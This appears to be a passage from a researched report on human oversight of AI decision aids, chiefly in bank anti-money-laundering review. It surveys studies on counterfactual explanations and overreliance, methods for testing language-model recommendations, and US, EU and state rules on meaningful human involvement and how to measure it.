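The few studies with professionals are small, and their results are not very encouraging. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) gave eight sitting US judges invented cases about whether to release a defendant before trial. The judges saw a recommendation from a risk-assessment tool their courts already used, made a decision, and then saw which single changes to the defendant's record would have changed the recommendation.

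All eight judges at first thought the hypothetical changes were real. One thought that a defendant who had missed two court dates had now missed only one. Once the judges understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored them and kept their original decisions. Four of the judges had received extra training on how to use the counterfactual explanations, but it made no difference.

The judges had a point, since a tool's response to a different record doesn't change the defendant's actual record. That response matters only to someone who is relying on the tool, and several judges said they gave the tool little weight. But one judge said that if a small change moved the recommendation a long way, he would start to question the tool's calculations. A bank could encourage staff to use the test this way, as a check on the tool, by putting it on a separate screen headed "How the tool responds".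 It should also stop hypothetical facts from being copied into the customer's file.

Lee and Chew (2023) found a stronger effect in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*. Seven therapists and ten lay people watched videos of stroke patients exercising and rated how well the patients moved, first on their own and again after seeing an AI's rating. One version of the tool showed the three measurements that most influenced the AI's rating. The other also described changes to the measurements that would have produced a different rating. Participants rated eight cases with each version, and the AI was wrong on five of the eight.

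The table shows how decisions differed when the tool included counterfactuals.

| | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 11 more out of 35 (+31 points) | 6 fewer out of 21 (−29 points) |
| Lay people | 28 more out of 50 (+56 points) | 4 fewer out of 30 (−13 points) |

With counterfactuals, the therapists rejected more of the AI's outputs, and the increase was about the same for correct and incorrect ones. At these rates, counterfactuals would improve their decisions only if the AI were wrong on more than about 48% of cases, and a tool that is wrong that often shouldn't be used. For lay people, the threshold is about 19%. Lee and Chew report a 21% reduction in overreliance, but this is the net gain in right decisions (29 out of 136) on a set of cases where the AI was usually wrong.

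Even these gains may come in large part from differences between the cases. After seeing wrong outputs, lay people were less accurate than in their own first answers, by 18 points without counterfactuals and 14 points with them, on a scale of 0 to 100. For therapists, the drops were 8.6 and 2.8 points. The drops were therefore about 4 and 6 points smaller with counterfactuals. These differences are far smaller than those in the table, which suggests that participants were already more accurate on the counterfactual cases before they saw the AI's rating.

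Counterfactuals also added 18 seconds to the 57 that each decision took without them. Participants' trust in the tool fell from 74 to 45 out of 100, which was closer to its accuracy of 37.5%.

Participants in those two studies read prepared counterfactuals. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) let some participants change the facts of a case themselves, using sliders and menus, while others saw a fixed explanation. They recruited 1,296 online workers for each of three tasks: predicting whether a defendant would break the law again, predicting whether a defendant would violate the terms of release, and guessing a person's profession from a short biography.

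The controls did not make people more accurate or less likely to follow wrong predictions. In the two tasks about defendants, people still found the AI's help more useful when they had the controls. They were also more likely to name age (in one task) or race and sex (in the other) as important to their decisions. Liu and colleagues suggest that testing scenarios may reinforce people's existing biases. An analyst who suspects a customer because of his nationality may keep trying combinations until she finds one in which nationality matters.

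Some people don't know what to do with the controls. In a pilot study with 15 students, some never touched them unless prompted, while others played with them at length. One student said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." A bank could avoid this by running a few standard tests on every alert and showing the results, such as "Changing the business: no effect".

Ranges may be more informative than single values. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), 236 people estimated house prices with the help of an AI. People who saw the range of values that would change the AI's prediction made better estimates than people who saw no explanation, but people who saw a single alternative value did not do significantly better than those with no explanation. Röber and colleagues call the ranges clearly superior, though they found no significant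 differences between the types of explanation. For the cash deposits, "below $9,000" would at least show where the AI's output changes more clearly than "$8,999".

### Testing a language model

An analyst can test a language model by editing the case file and asking again. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* combines several tests of this kind. Its software changes a fact that the model cited as important and checks whether the recommendation changes. It also removes a key piece of evidence and checks whether the model stops citing it and adjusts its reasons or recommendation. A third test makes changes that should have no effect, such as listing equivalent transactions in a different order.

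On synthetic alerts, a language model working alone responded properly to the removal of key evidence 39% of the time. This rose to 57% when the software supplied relevant documents for the model to cite, and to 76% when it also used the tests to check the model's answers. The paper doesn't name its models, so these rates may not apply to current ones, but a bank can run the same test on any model. If the analyst deletes the customer's business from the file and the new narrative still relies on it, she knows that the stated reasons don't reliably show what the recommendation depends on.

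The simplest test is to reword the facts of a case. "Twelve cash deposits of $9,500" and "$114,000 in cash, paid in over twelve visits in equal amounts" describe the same payments. If one wording leads to "escalate" and the other to "benign", the facts alone did not determine the recommendation. The software should treat that disagreement as a reason to abstain, and the analyst should not pick the answer that sounds better or ask again to break the tie.

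A few consistent answers do not rule out this problem. Suppose a model returns "escalate" for 80% of possible wordings and "benign" for the rest. The chance that three random wordings all give the same answer is 0.8³ + 0.2³, or about 52%. With ten wordings, it falls to about 11%, but even ten matching answers can all be wrong in the same way.

The analyst can also ask the tool for the strongest reasons to close the alert. A fluent argument proves little by itself, but it may bring up facts that the first narrative left out, such as bank statements showing that the cash came from the sale of a restaurant. She should make this request in a new session, because her earlier comments could influence the answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) offers some support for showing people the other side. When users highly trusted an AI assistant, giving them reasons why its advice might be wrong reduced overreliance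 and improved their final decisions in almost all the settings tested.

### Running the tool until it agrees

An analyst with a long queue may want the tool to label an alert "benign" so that she can close it. If one wording in five produces that label, she has an 89% chance of getting it at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.8¹⁰). She could then save one favourable run and discard the other nine. The file would show that she and the tool agreed, even though the tool usually gave the opposite answer.

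She can do this in good faith. If she already believes the customer is innocent, "escalate" looks like a mistake caused by poor wording, and "benign" looks like the correct reading of the case.

The software should log every run and keep the original output attached to the alert. Reviewers should see a summary of all the runs, such as "benign in 2 of 10 runs", not just the last result. A test run should never be able to close an alert or replace its official score. If the analyst discovers that the bank recorded the wrong business, she should correct the customer's record and attach the evidence, not treat the correction as a hypothetical test.

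Logging test runs makes people explore less freely if they expect to answer for what they try. The bank can reduce this effect by leaving the number of test runs out of performance reviews and examining only cases where an analyst relied on an unusual result.

### Customers who could not exist

Changing one fact can produce an impossible case. When the analyst makes the three-month-old account ten years old, the file still contains only three months of payments. The model's training data may include no such customer, so the analyst can learn little about real ten-year-old accounts from its score of 74.

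Automatic searches have the same problem. In the data on law students, race could only be 0 or 1, but Wachter and colleagues' first search produced values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search returned grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4 for students whose real averages were 3.7 and 2.7. A better distance measure produced sensible grades.

The software should therefore limit each fact to possible values and change related facts together. If the analyst enters an older account, it should require a longer payment history or withhold the score. The What-If Tool avoids invented cases by finding the most similar real one. For a bank, this would be a real customer with a comparable account and a different output, with identifying details removed. However, a new laundering scheme may involve a combination of facts that the bank has never seen, so the software should reject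 impossible entries but only warn about unusual ones.

### Does exploring create false confidence?

After twenty test runs, an analyst may feel that she understands the model without being any better at predicting its output. In the house-price experiment by Röber and colleagues, no type of explanation made people significantly better at predicting the AI's output for a new house. People who saw ranges still let the AI decide more often than people who saw no explanation, at least when they had all the facts about the house. Relying on the AI was usually sensible in that experiment because it was more accurate than the participants.

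The same confidence could be harmful with a worse model. In a simulated loan-approval game, *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) found that people were more accepting of even a deliberately less accurate AI when they could interpret its reasoning or challenge it. In *ACTER* (2024), explaining to non-experts how different actions would have avoided an AI driver's car crashes did not help them diagnose or correct the failures.

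One remedy is to make the analyst predict the new score before each run. If she expects the restaurant to lower the score and it stays at 82, she learns that she has misunderstood the model. Without a prediction, she can easily persuade herself that she expected the result.

Experience with the tool may not correct a mistaken impression. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions, though the experiments gave them much less information than they would have about real patients. A bank therefore needs a record of how often the tool is right, because an analyst can't learn this from exploring a few alerts.

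### Building a library of cases

To build a case library, several experts decide each case independently, without seeing the tool's output. They then compare their answers and record the agreed outcome and the reasons for it. If they can't agree, they should record the disagreement, and the right output for that case may be no recommendation. The bank tests the tool on every case in the library before releasing it and again after every change to the model, its instructions or its data.

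Pairs of cases that differ in one respect are especially useful, because the experts can decide in advance whether the difference should matter. The bank could include these pairs:

| What differs | Should the recommendation change? |
|---|---|
| Twelve deposits of $9,500, or twelve of $8,900 | No, if the pattern suggests evasion either way |
| Restaurant with no sales records, or with records that match irregular deposits | Yes |
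| Customer's nationality | No, if nothing else in the case makes it relevant |
| Same facts in different words | No |

Testing the first pair would have revealed the cliff at $9,000 before any analyst saw it. Unlike a live test, this test compares the model's response with a judgement about the law that experts made beforehand. That judgement can also be wrong, so the bank should review it when the rules or criminals' methods change.

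Testing a tool on a small library of cases can't prove that it's safe. If the tool makes no errors on 50 cases, its true error rate on similar cases could be as high as about 6%. If it makes five errors on 100 cases, the plausible range is roughly 2% to 11%. The library also needs plenty of difficult cases, so the tool's overall error rate on the library won't match its rate in the daily queue.

An update can be harmful even if it raises the model's total score. Suppose a new version corrects six errors in a library of 100 cases but gets four others wrong that the old version got right. Accuracy rises by two percentage points, but the four new errors are on the kinds of alert where analysts had learned to trust the tool. The bank should list these cases and warn the analysts about them before it installs the update.

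Vendors have begun to publish tests of this kind. *Where in the Loop?* (Holmes, 2025) describes a test of six AI models on 120 compliance tasks by EQS Group, the compliance-software company where Holmes works. The models were often more than 90% accurate on clear, rule-based work. On data analysis, the best model scored 88% and the worst 28%. Newer models now perform much better than the test's top two, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, but a 60-point gap is a good reason for a bank to test the exact model it plans to use.

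Holmes concludes that compliance work needs specialised AI rather than broad chatbots. Her company has an interest in selling specialised AI, and the two models she singles out as the strongest are both general-purpose. A bank should write its own test cases and keep some of them secret from its vendor, which could otherwise tune its product to pass them all.

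## What do laws and regulators require of the interface and the reviewer?

Few rules prescribe what a reviewer's screen should show, so a bank can adopt or ignore most of the designs described so far. Some rules, such as the EU's AI Act, require human oversight directly. Whether many other rules apply depends on human involvement. If a person really makes the decision, the organisation avoids some or all of the duties that come with automation. It therefore has a reason to prove that its reviewers think for themselves, and to exaggerate how much they do.

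### US guidance on bank models

The bank analyst's duty to report comes from the federal rule on suspicious transactions, which applies whatever the tool recommends. The main US guidance on the tool itself is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve issued it in April with the two other federal bank regulators. It replaces SR 11-7, the general guidance on bank models since 2011, and a 2021 statement on models used for anti-money-laundering work.

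SR 26-2 covers methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. It leaves out fixed rules with no such theory behind them, and a footnote leaves out generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A single alert screen can therefore combine outputs inside and outside the guidance:

| What the analyst sees | Does SR 26-2 cover it? |
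|---|---|
| A flag from a fixed rule, such as "cash deposits of $9,000 or more" | No |
| A risk score from a machine-learning model | Yes |
| A narrative drafted by a language model | No |
| A verdict from an AI agent that investigated the customer | No |

The guidance therefore omits the outputs that contain the most judgements made on the analyst's behalf. Under the same footnote, banks are to use their own risk management to determine the controls for such tools.

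SR 26-2 is not binding, even for the risk score. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The regulators expect SR 26-2 to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis of a model by objective experts who are independent enough to be candid and have enough standing to get changes made. An analyst who overrides a recommendation is judging a customer rather than the model, so she is not providing effective challenge, but those experts could use her overrides to decide what to examine. The Federal Reserve also notes that people who use a model's output benefit from understanding its limitations and supplementing it with other analysis. That supports showing the payments beside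 the score, though the text does not require it.

Vendors often withhold their code and data, but the guidance still expects the bank to learn how a vendor's model works and to check its results against real outcomes. The bank can do much of this with a case library, without access to the code.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has the most direct requirements for the interface. It applies them to high-risk systems, which include tools for scoring people's credit, sorting job applicants and assessing claims for public benefits. Under Article 14, the *provider*, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, and the design must include suitable interface tools. The people who oversee the system must be able to:

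- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- stop it safely

Article 26 separately requires the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them.

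The Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but amendments that year delayed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

The Dutch childcare-benefit model would probably be high-risk under these rules, and an official who saw only a number could hardly interpret its output correctly. An EU bank's alert tool probably would not be high-risk, because Annex III lists credit scoring but exempts tools that detect financial fraud, and it doesn't list monitoring customers for money laundering.

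The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation covers part of the analyst's work. From July 2027, it requires meaningful human intervention when a bank uses AI to decide whether to accept, refuse or keep a customer. The customer can ask for an explanation of the decision and challenge it, unless it concerns a report of suspicious activity.

### Does awareness of automation bias help?

According to Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Article 14 seems to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They found little in the legislative history to explain why it names only automation bias. They mainly criticize the Act for giving the duty to the wrong party, or at least to only one of the right ones. The provider must enable people to stay aware of automation bias but controls only the interface and the instructions. The bias occurs at the deployer, where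 workload, training, fatigue and accountability all affect it.

Laux and Ruschemeier also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as mere notification. A vendor could, for example, just add "Users may over-rely on this system" to the manual. The experiments on training and general warnings suggest that this would achieve very little.

Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue for a stricter reading. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so providers should have to take measures that make the bias less likely. Deployers should share this duty where they control the causes, because Article 26 already requires them to choose competent reviewers and support them. On this reading, a bank that gave its loan officers an excellent interface but only 30 seconds per application would be in breach. No court has yet ruled on whether this reading is correct.

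A stricter duty could also make reviewers reject too many correct outputs. A provider worried about a fine might make its tool express doubt about everything, since the Act mentions overreliance but not underreliance. The provider would avoid blame, but the extra errors would harm the deployer and the people it decides about. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, hedges also led participants to reject correct outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's focus on overreliance may reflect a choice to accept some human error in order to keep decisions with people.

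Enforcement would be difficult under either reading, because awareness is a state of mind and a single decision rarely proves bias. A reviewer who accepts a wrong output may have weighed it carefully and still made a mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely mostly on expert witnesses, who could examine the working conditions, the instructions and the time spent on each decision.

Those experts would also need to know what the right decision was. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from Langer and colleagues, a provider treats a hiring tool as unfair if it selects any group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group. The tool invites three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is only 75% of the men's, but inviting one more woman would make the rates equal. A reviewer who lets the result stand may be showing automation bias, or she may have sensibly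 concluded that seven invitations are too few to show that the tool is unfair.

They propose that the technical standards that will accompany the Act should refer to current research on how people use AI. This would be better than writing one measure into law, because experimental results often conflict. But a standard that only refers to the research would leave small providers to interpret those conflicting results without instructions.

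### When does a score become the decision?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

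In December 2023, the *SCHUFA* judgment of the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to argue, as they could for years, that Article 22 did not apply because an employee made the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan. A woman whose bank had refused her a loan asked SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of how it calculated scores, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

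The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case said a low score almost always led to a refusal. The Court of Justice was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the woman would have to ask the bank how the score worked, and the bank generally didn't know.

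*SCHUFA* matters for interface design because its test depends on how people use an output, not on what the vendor calls it. A vendor can label its score "for information only" and still be making the decision if its customers nearly always follow the score. The judgment doesn't set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and a high rate of agreement doesn't settle the question by itself. A company that wants to stay outside Article 22 needs other evidence that its reviewers do more than pass the score on.

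Similarly, under UK statutory changes that took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The changes also let organisations make most significant decisions by automated means, provided that they inform the person and allow them to respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

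The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has long held in its AI guidance that a reviewer's involvement must be active and not a token gesture. Reviewers need the authority and competence to go against a recommendation. They should interpret it and consider all the available input data and other relevant factors. If they routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, the ICO may regard their decisions as solely automated.

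Under this test, the Cigna doctors' denials would almost certainly count as automated, since the doctors did not open the files. The Dutch official's case is harder because she had authority and read the family's file, but could not interpret a number that came without reasons.

### Colorado's presumption that the output mattered

Colorado has gone furthest in defining what an organisation must prove about a reviewer. Its *Senate Bill 26-189* replaced an earlier state AI law that never took effect. It applies from 1 January 2027 to decisions about education, jobs, housing, finance, insurance, healthcare and essential public services. The law covers an automated tool if its output "materially influences" such a decision, meaning the output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome.

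The attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruitment newsletter, quotes the main provisions and notes that the rules are adopted but not yet final. The rules presume that a tool materially influenced a decision if it produced a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the employer reviewed that output before or during the decision.

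The employer can rebut this with evidence about the person who decided. Relevant evidence includes that she:

- independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the tool's output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority to conduct her own review
- had expertise in the subject

The rules give the example of a hiring manager who reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each one's AI score. The presumption applies because she saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. The employer could not rebut the presumption if she had hired the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

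The presumption makes sense given the experiments, in which seeing a recommendation early swayed even professionals. A rejected applicant would find it very hard to prove that a score had influenced a manager, whereas the employer at least controls the records.

But the rebuttal evidence shows how the review was conducted, not whether the score influenced the reviewer. A manager can spend 20 minutes on a candidate's work samples and still view them more harshly because of a low score at the top of the page. Time alone did not protect the radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment from the influence of the AI's flags. An employer could therefore rebut the presumption even when the score changed the outcome. The manager's own first assessment, recorded and locked before the score appears, would be much better evidence than a time stamp.

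The rules also treat an employer's decision to depart from the tool's output as relevant evidence. This reverses the pressure that naviHealth's target put on its staff, but it could also encourage unnecessary overrides. If the tool is right about a candidate, a manager who rejects its advice makes a worse decision while creating evidence that helps her employer.

#### What happens when the employer can't rebut it?

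A thoughtless review brings the tool under Colorado's law but doesn't by itself break that law. The organisation must then tell people that it uses the tool. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation must explain the tool's role within 30 days. The person can ask for instructions on correcting wrong data and for a new human review, which the organisation must provide as far as is commercially reasonable. According to Staney, the rules give the organisation 45 days to finish the review and forbid AI from assisting.

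Under the statute, the person who does this second review must be trained for the task and have authority to change the decision. The reviewer must consider the available relevant primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the output's intended use, its important limitations, the kinds of data it is based on and the main factors that produced it.

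These requirements could directly affect screen design. A form that opens with "uphold the denial" already selected would be hard to reconcile with the ban on defaulting to the output. A score with no reasons would also fail, because the reviewer could not learn the main factors. Because AI is not allowed to assist, the organisation also needs a version of its case file that a person can review without the tool's summary, which will be expensive for an insurer that has let its software replace the readable file.

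Developers must also tell their customers about the tool's known limitations and important updates, and give them instructions for human review. A bank or employer could show a specific limitation, such as "less accurate for applicants with short credit histories", as a warning on the relevant cases, which is more useful than leaving it in a manual.

The law may also encourage designs that don't recommend anything, because it doesn't cover tools that only summarise, organise or present information for human review. This exclusion applies only if the tool produces no score, ranking, recommendation, classification, prediction or other inference that materially influences the decision. A plain table of an applicant's income and debts would be excluded. A hypothesis-driven tool that weighs each fact for and against an applicant would probably be covered, because each weight is an inference. A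 summary that calls an applicant's income unstable would probably be covered too, though a vendor might well argue otherwise.

#### The bank analyst is exempt

The Colorado General Assembly excluded from its law activities relating to technology for anti-money-laundering controls, sanctions compliance and fraud prevention, with a limit on facial recognition in sanctions work. The law also does not require anyone to make a disclosure that would compromise such a programme. It therefore doesn't cover the analyst's alerts, but it does cover a colleague at the same bank who uses a score to refuse loans.

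Exempting the notices makes sense because telling a customer about a suspicious activity report is illegal. That reason doesn't apply to the review itself, because a bank could give its analyst time, evidence and authority without telling the customer anything.

#### Enforcement is on hold

Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and he has agreed not to for now. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in federal court to block the 2024 act, and the US government joined the case on xAI's side. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), issued in April at the parties' joint request, bars the attorney general from starting any enforcement or investigation. The order also covers laws passed in the same session to replace the 2024 act, including Senate Bill 26-189.

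The hold lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI has 28 days after the rules are finally adopted to make that request. If that period began on 19 November, xAI could file as late as 17 December, and the court would then have to rule the next day for the hold to end on 1 January. The law will therefore almost certainly take effect before anyone can enforce it. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that violations committed during the hold will remain exempt from penalties and investigation after it ends.

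Businesses want more certainty. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked the state, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, to narrow the presumption and delay the duties until at least 12 months after the final rules. The attorney general had promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw points out that this promise doesn't bind future enforcement. He has a point about timing, because an employer can't go back and create records of how its managers made past decisions.

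### California's test of human involvement

California's rules on automated decisions also apply from 1 January 2027, to businesses covered by its consumer privacy law. They cover a tool only if it substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), an analysis for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, compares the two states' approaches. The table shows California's test alongside the evidence that can rebut Colorado's presumption.

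| | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tool covered if a person decides? | Only if the person's involvement fails the test | Presumed so if the person saw the output |
| What must the person know? | How to interpret and use the output | The subject of the decision |
| What must she examine? | The output and any other relevant information | Substantial information other than the output |
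| Does time count? | Not mentioned in the test | Yes, the time reasonably necessary |
| What authority does she need? | To make or change the decision | To conduct her own review |

California's rules would not cover an employer whose hiring manager interviews every candidate, understands the score and can depart from it. Colorado's law covers the same employer by default, and the employer has to produce evidence to show that it falls outside the law. If the manager hires the top-scoring candidate without looking further, the employer is covered in both states.

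California requires more of a business once a tool is covered. Before using the tool, the business must explain how it works and what part a person plays. With some exceptions, it must also offer people either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

Tests for meaningful human involvement are hard to apply to long ranked lists. The law firm Littler notes that such involvement may be impractical when software ranks thousands of applicants for a few jobs. Suppose 2,000 people apply and a recruiter carefully reads the top 20 applications. She is fully involved in choosing among those 20, but the ranking alone has rejected the other 1,980. The same happens when a bank's software closes low-scoring alerts. An organisation should test for human involvement in the decisions that disadvantage people, including those no reviewer sees.

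### Medical software that a doctor can check

Under US law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device, but a 2016 law excludes some software that supports clinical decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued in final form in January, explains how the agency applies this exclusion. Like SR 26-2, it is nonbinding guidance.

The software must meet four criteria to avoid being classed as a device. First, it must not analyse medical images or signals, so AI that reads mammograms is always a device. Second, it must display or analyse medical information. Third, it must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. Fourth, the professional must be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation, because the developer must not intend her to rely primarily on the recommendation.

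To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA expects the software or its labelling to explain in plain language:

- what the software is for, and which professionals and patients it suits
- what data it needs
- how its method works and how the developer validated it
- what is known and unknown about the particular patient, including missing or unexpected data

The last item is the most useful during a decision. It is similar to the list of missing facts suggested for bank alerts. The other items help the clinician judge the software in general, but the developer can put them in the labelling, so she may never see them while treating a patient.

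The criterion depends on what the developer intends and enables, not on what doctors do. Software can meet it by showing the reasons for a recommendation, even if most doctors accept the recommendation without reading them. The experiments on explanations suggest that many would. But the FDA doesn't regard software for urgent decisions as meeting the criterion, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for the recommendation.

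Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options generally counted as a device. In the 2026 guidance, the FDA says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

The evidence that lists of options protect doctors' judgement was never strong, so the looser line may weaken that protection less than it seems to. In the sepsis experiment, lists did not lead to better decisions than a single recommendation. But under the looser line, someone has to decide that only one option is appropriate, and if the developer gets this wrong, the doctor sees no alternative that might make her doubt the recommendation.

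### Low-confidence outputs in drug factories

The EU's draft Annex 22, on AI in drug manufacturing, covers uncertain outputs in more detail than any of the other texts. It belongs to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice, which sets quality standards for drug makers. The European Commission published the draft in July 2025 and took comments until October. A final version may differ from the draft provisions below.

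For tasks that directly affect patients' safety, product quality or data integrity, the draft allows only models that do not learn during use and always give the same output for the same input. It excludes language models from these tasks but permits them in less critical ones if qualified staff check that the outputs are suitable.

When a model classifies something, the system should log the model's confidence in each result. If the confidence is very low, the manufacturer should consider having the model abstain by returning "undecided" instead of an unreliable answer. For example, a camera system that inspects vials for glass particles could pass the clean ones, reject the obviously contaminated ones and send the doubtful ones to a trained inspector without suggesting an answer.

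The draft also requires manufacturers to keep records of human review if they rely on it to justify testing a model less thoroughly. For critical uses, the reviewer may have to review or test every output. Banks could usefully adopt this principle. If a vendor answers a question about its error rate by saying that an analyst reviews every alert, it is relying on the analyst as a safety control, so someone should measure the analyst's performance.

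The draft gives explanations a narrower role than most products do. During testing, the system should record which features contributed to each classification, using methods such as SHAP or heatmaps, and staff should review whether those features are appropriate. This fits the evidence that feature attributions are more useful to people who audit a model than to those who decide individual cases.

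### Which designs do the rules call for?

The rules agree most on the reviewer's authority and access to evidence. They contain much less about the order in which she sees information, although the experiments show that this order can change her decision. The table lists the closest legal support for each design, some of which is only guidance or a draft.

| Design feature | Rules that call for it |
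|---|---|
| Underlying evidence available to the reviewer | Colorado (second review and rebuttal); California; ICO guidance |
| Main reasons for the output | Colorado (second review); FDA guidance; EU AI Act, as part of interpreting the output |
| Known limitations of the tool | EU AI Act; Colorado; FDA guidance; SR 26-2 |
| Help in staying aware of automation bias | EU AI Act |
| Override that works | EU AI Act; Colorado; California; ICO guidance |
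| Missing or unexpected data marked | FDA guidance |
| "Undecided" when confidence is very low | Annex 22 draft |
| No outcome selected in advance | None expressly; Colorado's ban on defaulting to the output comes closest |
| Enough time for each case | Colorado (rebuttal); FDA guidance, by excluding urgent decisions |
| Record of the human review | Annex 22 draft, where review replaces testing; Colorado, in practice, for rebuttal |
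| Reviewer's own answer recorded before the output appears | None, though it would be strong evidence in Colorado |
| Evidence against the recommendation | None |

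## How can an organisation tell whether its experts are in control?

A bank could satisfy Colorado's evidence test with a trained analyst who has time, authority and access to the payments, and still not know whether she would notice a wrong recommendation. To find out, it has to measure how often she rejects wrong recommendations and how often she accepts right ones. Most management reports don't include either figure.

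Recent definitions of effective oversight focus on its results. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Gaube and colleagues judge it by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking the AI Act's oversight duty. With a checklist, an auditor asks whether the system has a stop button and whether someone has told the reviewer about automation bias. In an empirical test, the auditor watches reviewers at work and counts the errors they catch. The checklist takes little effort, but an organisation can pass it even if its reviewers catch no errors. The test requires expertise in running experiments, and its results may not hold after a software update or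 a change of staff. The paper suggests starting with a checklist and testing where the answers are unclear. A bank has less reason to wait before testing, because it already has reviewers and a queue of cases to test them on.

### Override rates, accuracy, trust and time

Suppose a tool gives the wrong recommendation on 20 of 1,000 alerts. For simplicity, each alert ends in either a report or a closure, so overriding a wrong recommendation always produces the right decision. Three analysts each override the tool 20 times, and a fourth never does.

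| | Override rate | Wrong outputs rejected (of 20) | Right outputs rejected (of 980) | Final decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 2% | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| Analyst B | 2% | 10 | 10 | 98% |
| Analyst C | 2% | 0 | 20 | 96% |
| Analyst D | 0% | 0 | 0 | 98% |

An override rate of 2% is perfect for A but harmful for C. The rate does, however, limit the share of the tool's errors that analysts can be catching. If it fell to 0.2% while the tool still erred on 2% of alerts, they could be catching at most a tenth of the errors.

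Final accuracy doesn't show whether experts are in control either. B catches half the tool's errors and D catches none, yet both are right 98% of the time. Raees and Papangelis found that 16 of the 22 experiments in their review measured accuracy. Eight measured how often people agreed with the AI, and eight measured how often they switched to its answer. Neither rate accounts for whether the AI was right.

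Asking analysts how much they rely on the AI is not enough. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's own ratings of how much they relied on an AI explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with it. Even if the ratings had matched agreement perfectly, they would not have shown whether people agreed with the right outputs.

A very short time per case is a warning sign, and the Cigna doctors' 1.2 seconds was too short for a real review. But a long review is weak evidence that the expert is in control, since the veterinary radiologists took their time and the AI's flags still influenced them.

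### Wrong outputs rejected, right outputs kept

The simplest useful measures are the share of wrong outputs that experts reject and the share of right outputs that they keep. A bank needs both, since an analyst could score 100% on the first by rejecting everything.

A combined score for appropriate reliance can hide the figure that matters most, which is how often people override wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the combined score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A bank that chose the screen with explanations for its higher combined score would have gained no protection against the tool's errors.

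Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that even the two separate shares mix judgement with coincidence. An analyst who keeps a right output may simply have reached the same answer herself. They therefore record the person's answer before the advice appears, and count only the cases where the two disagree and one of them is right:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers followed by right advice

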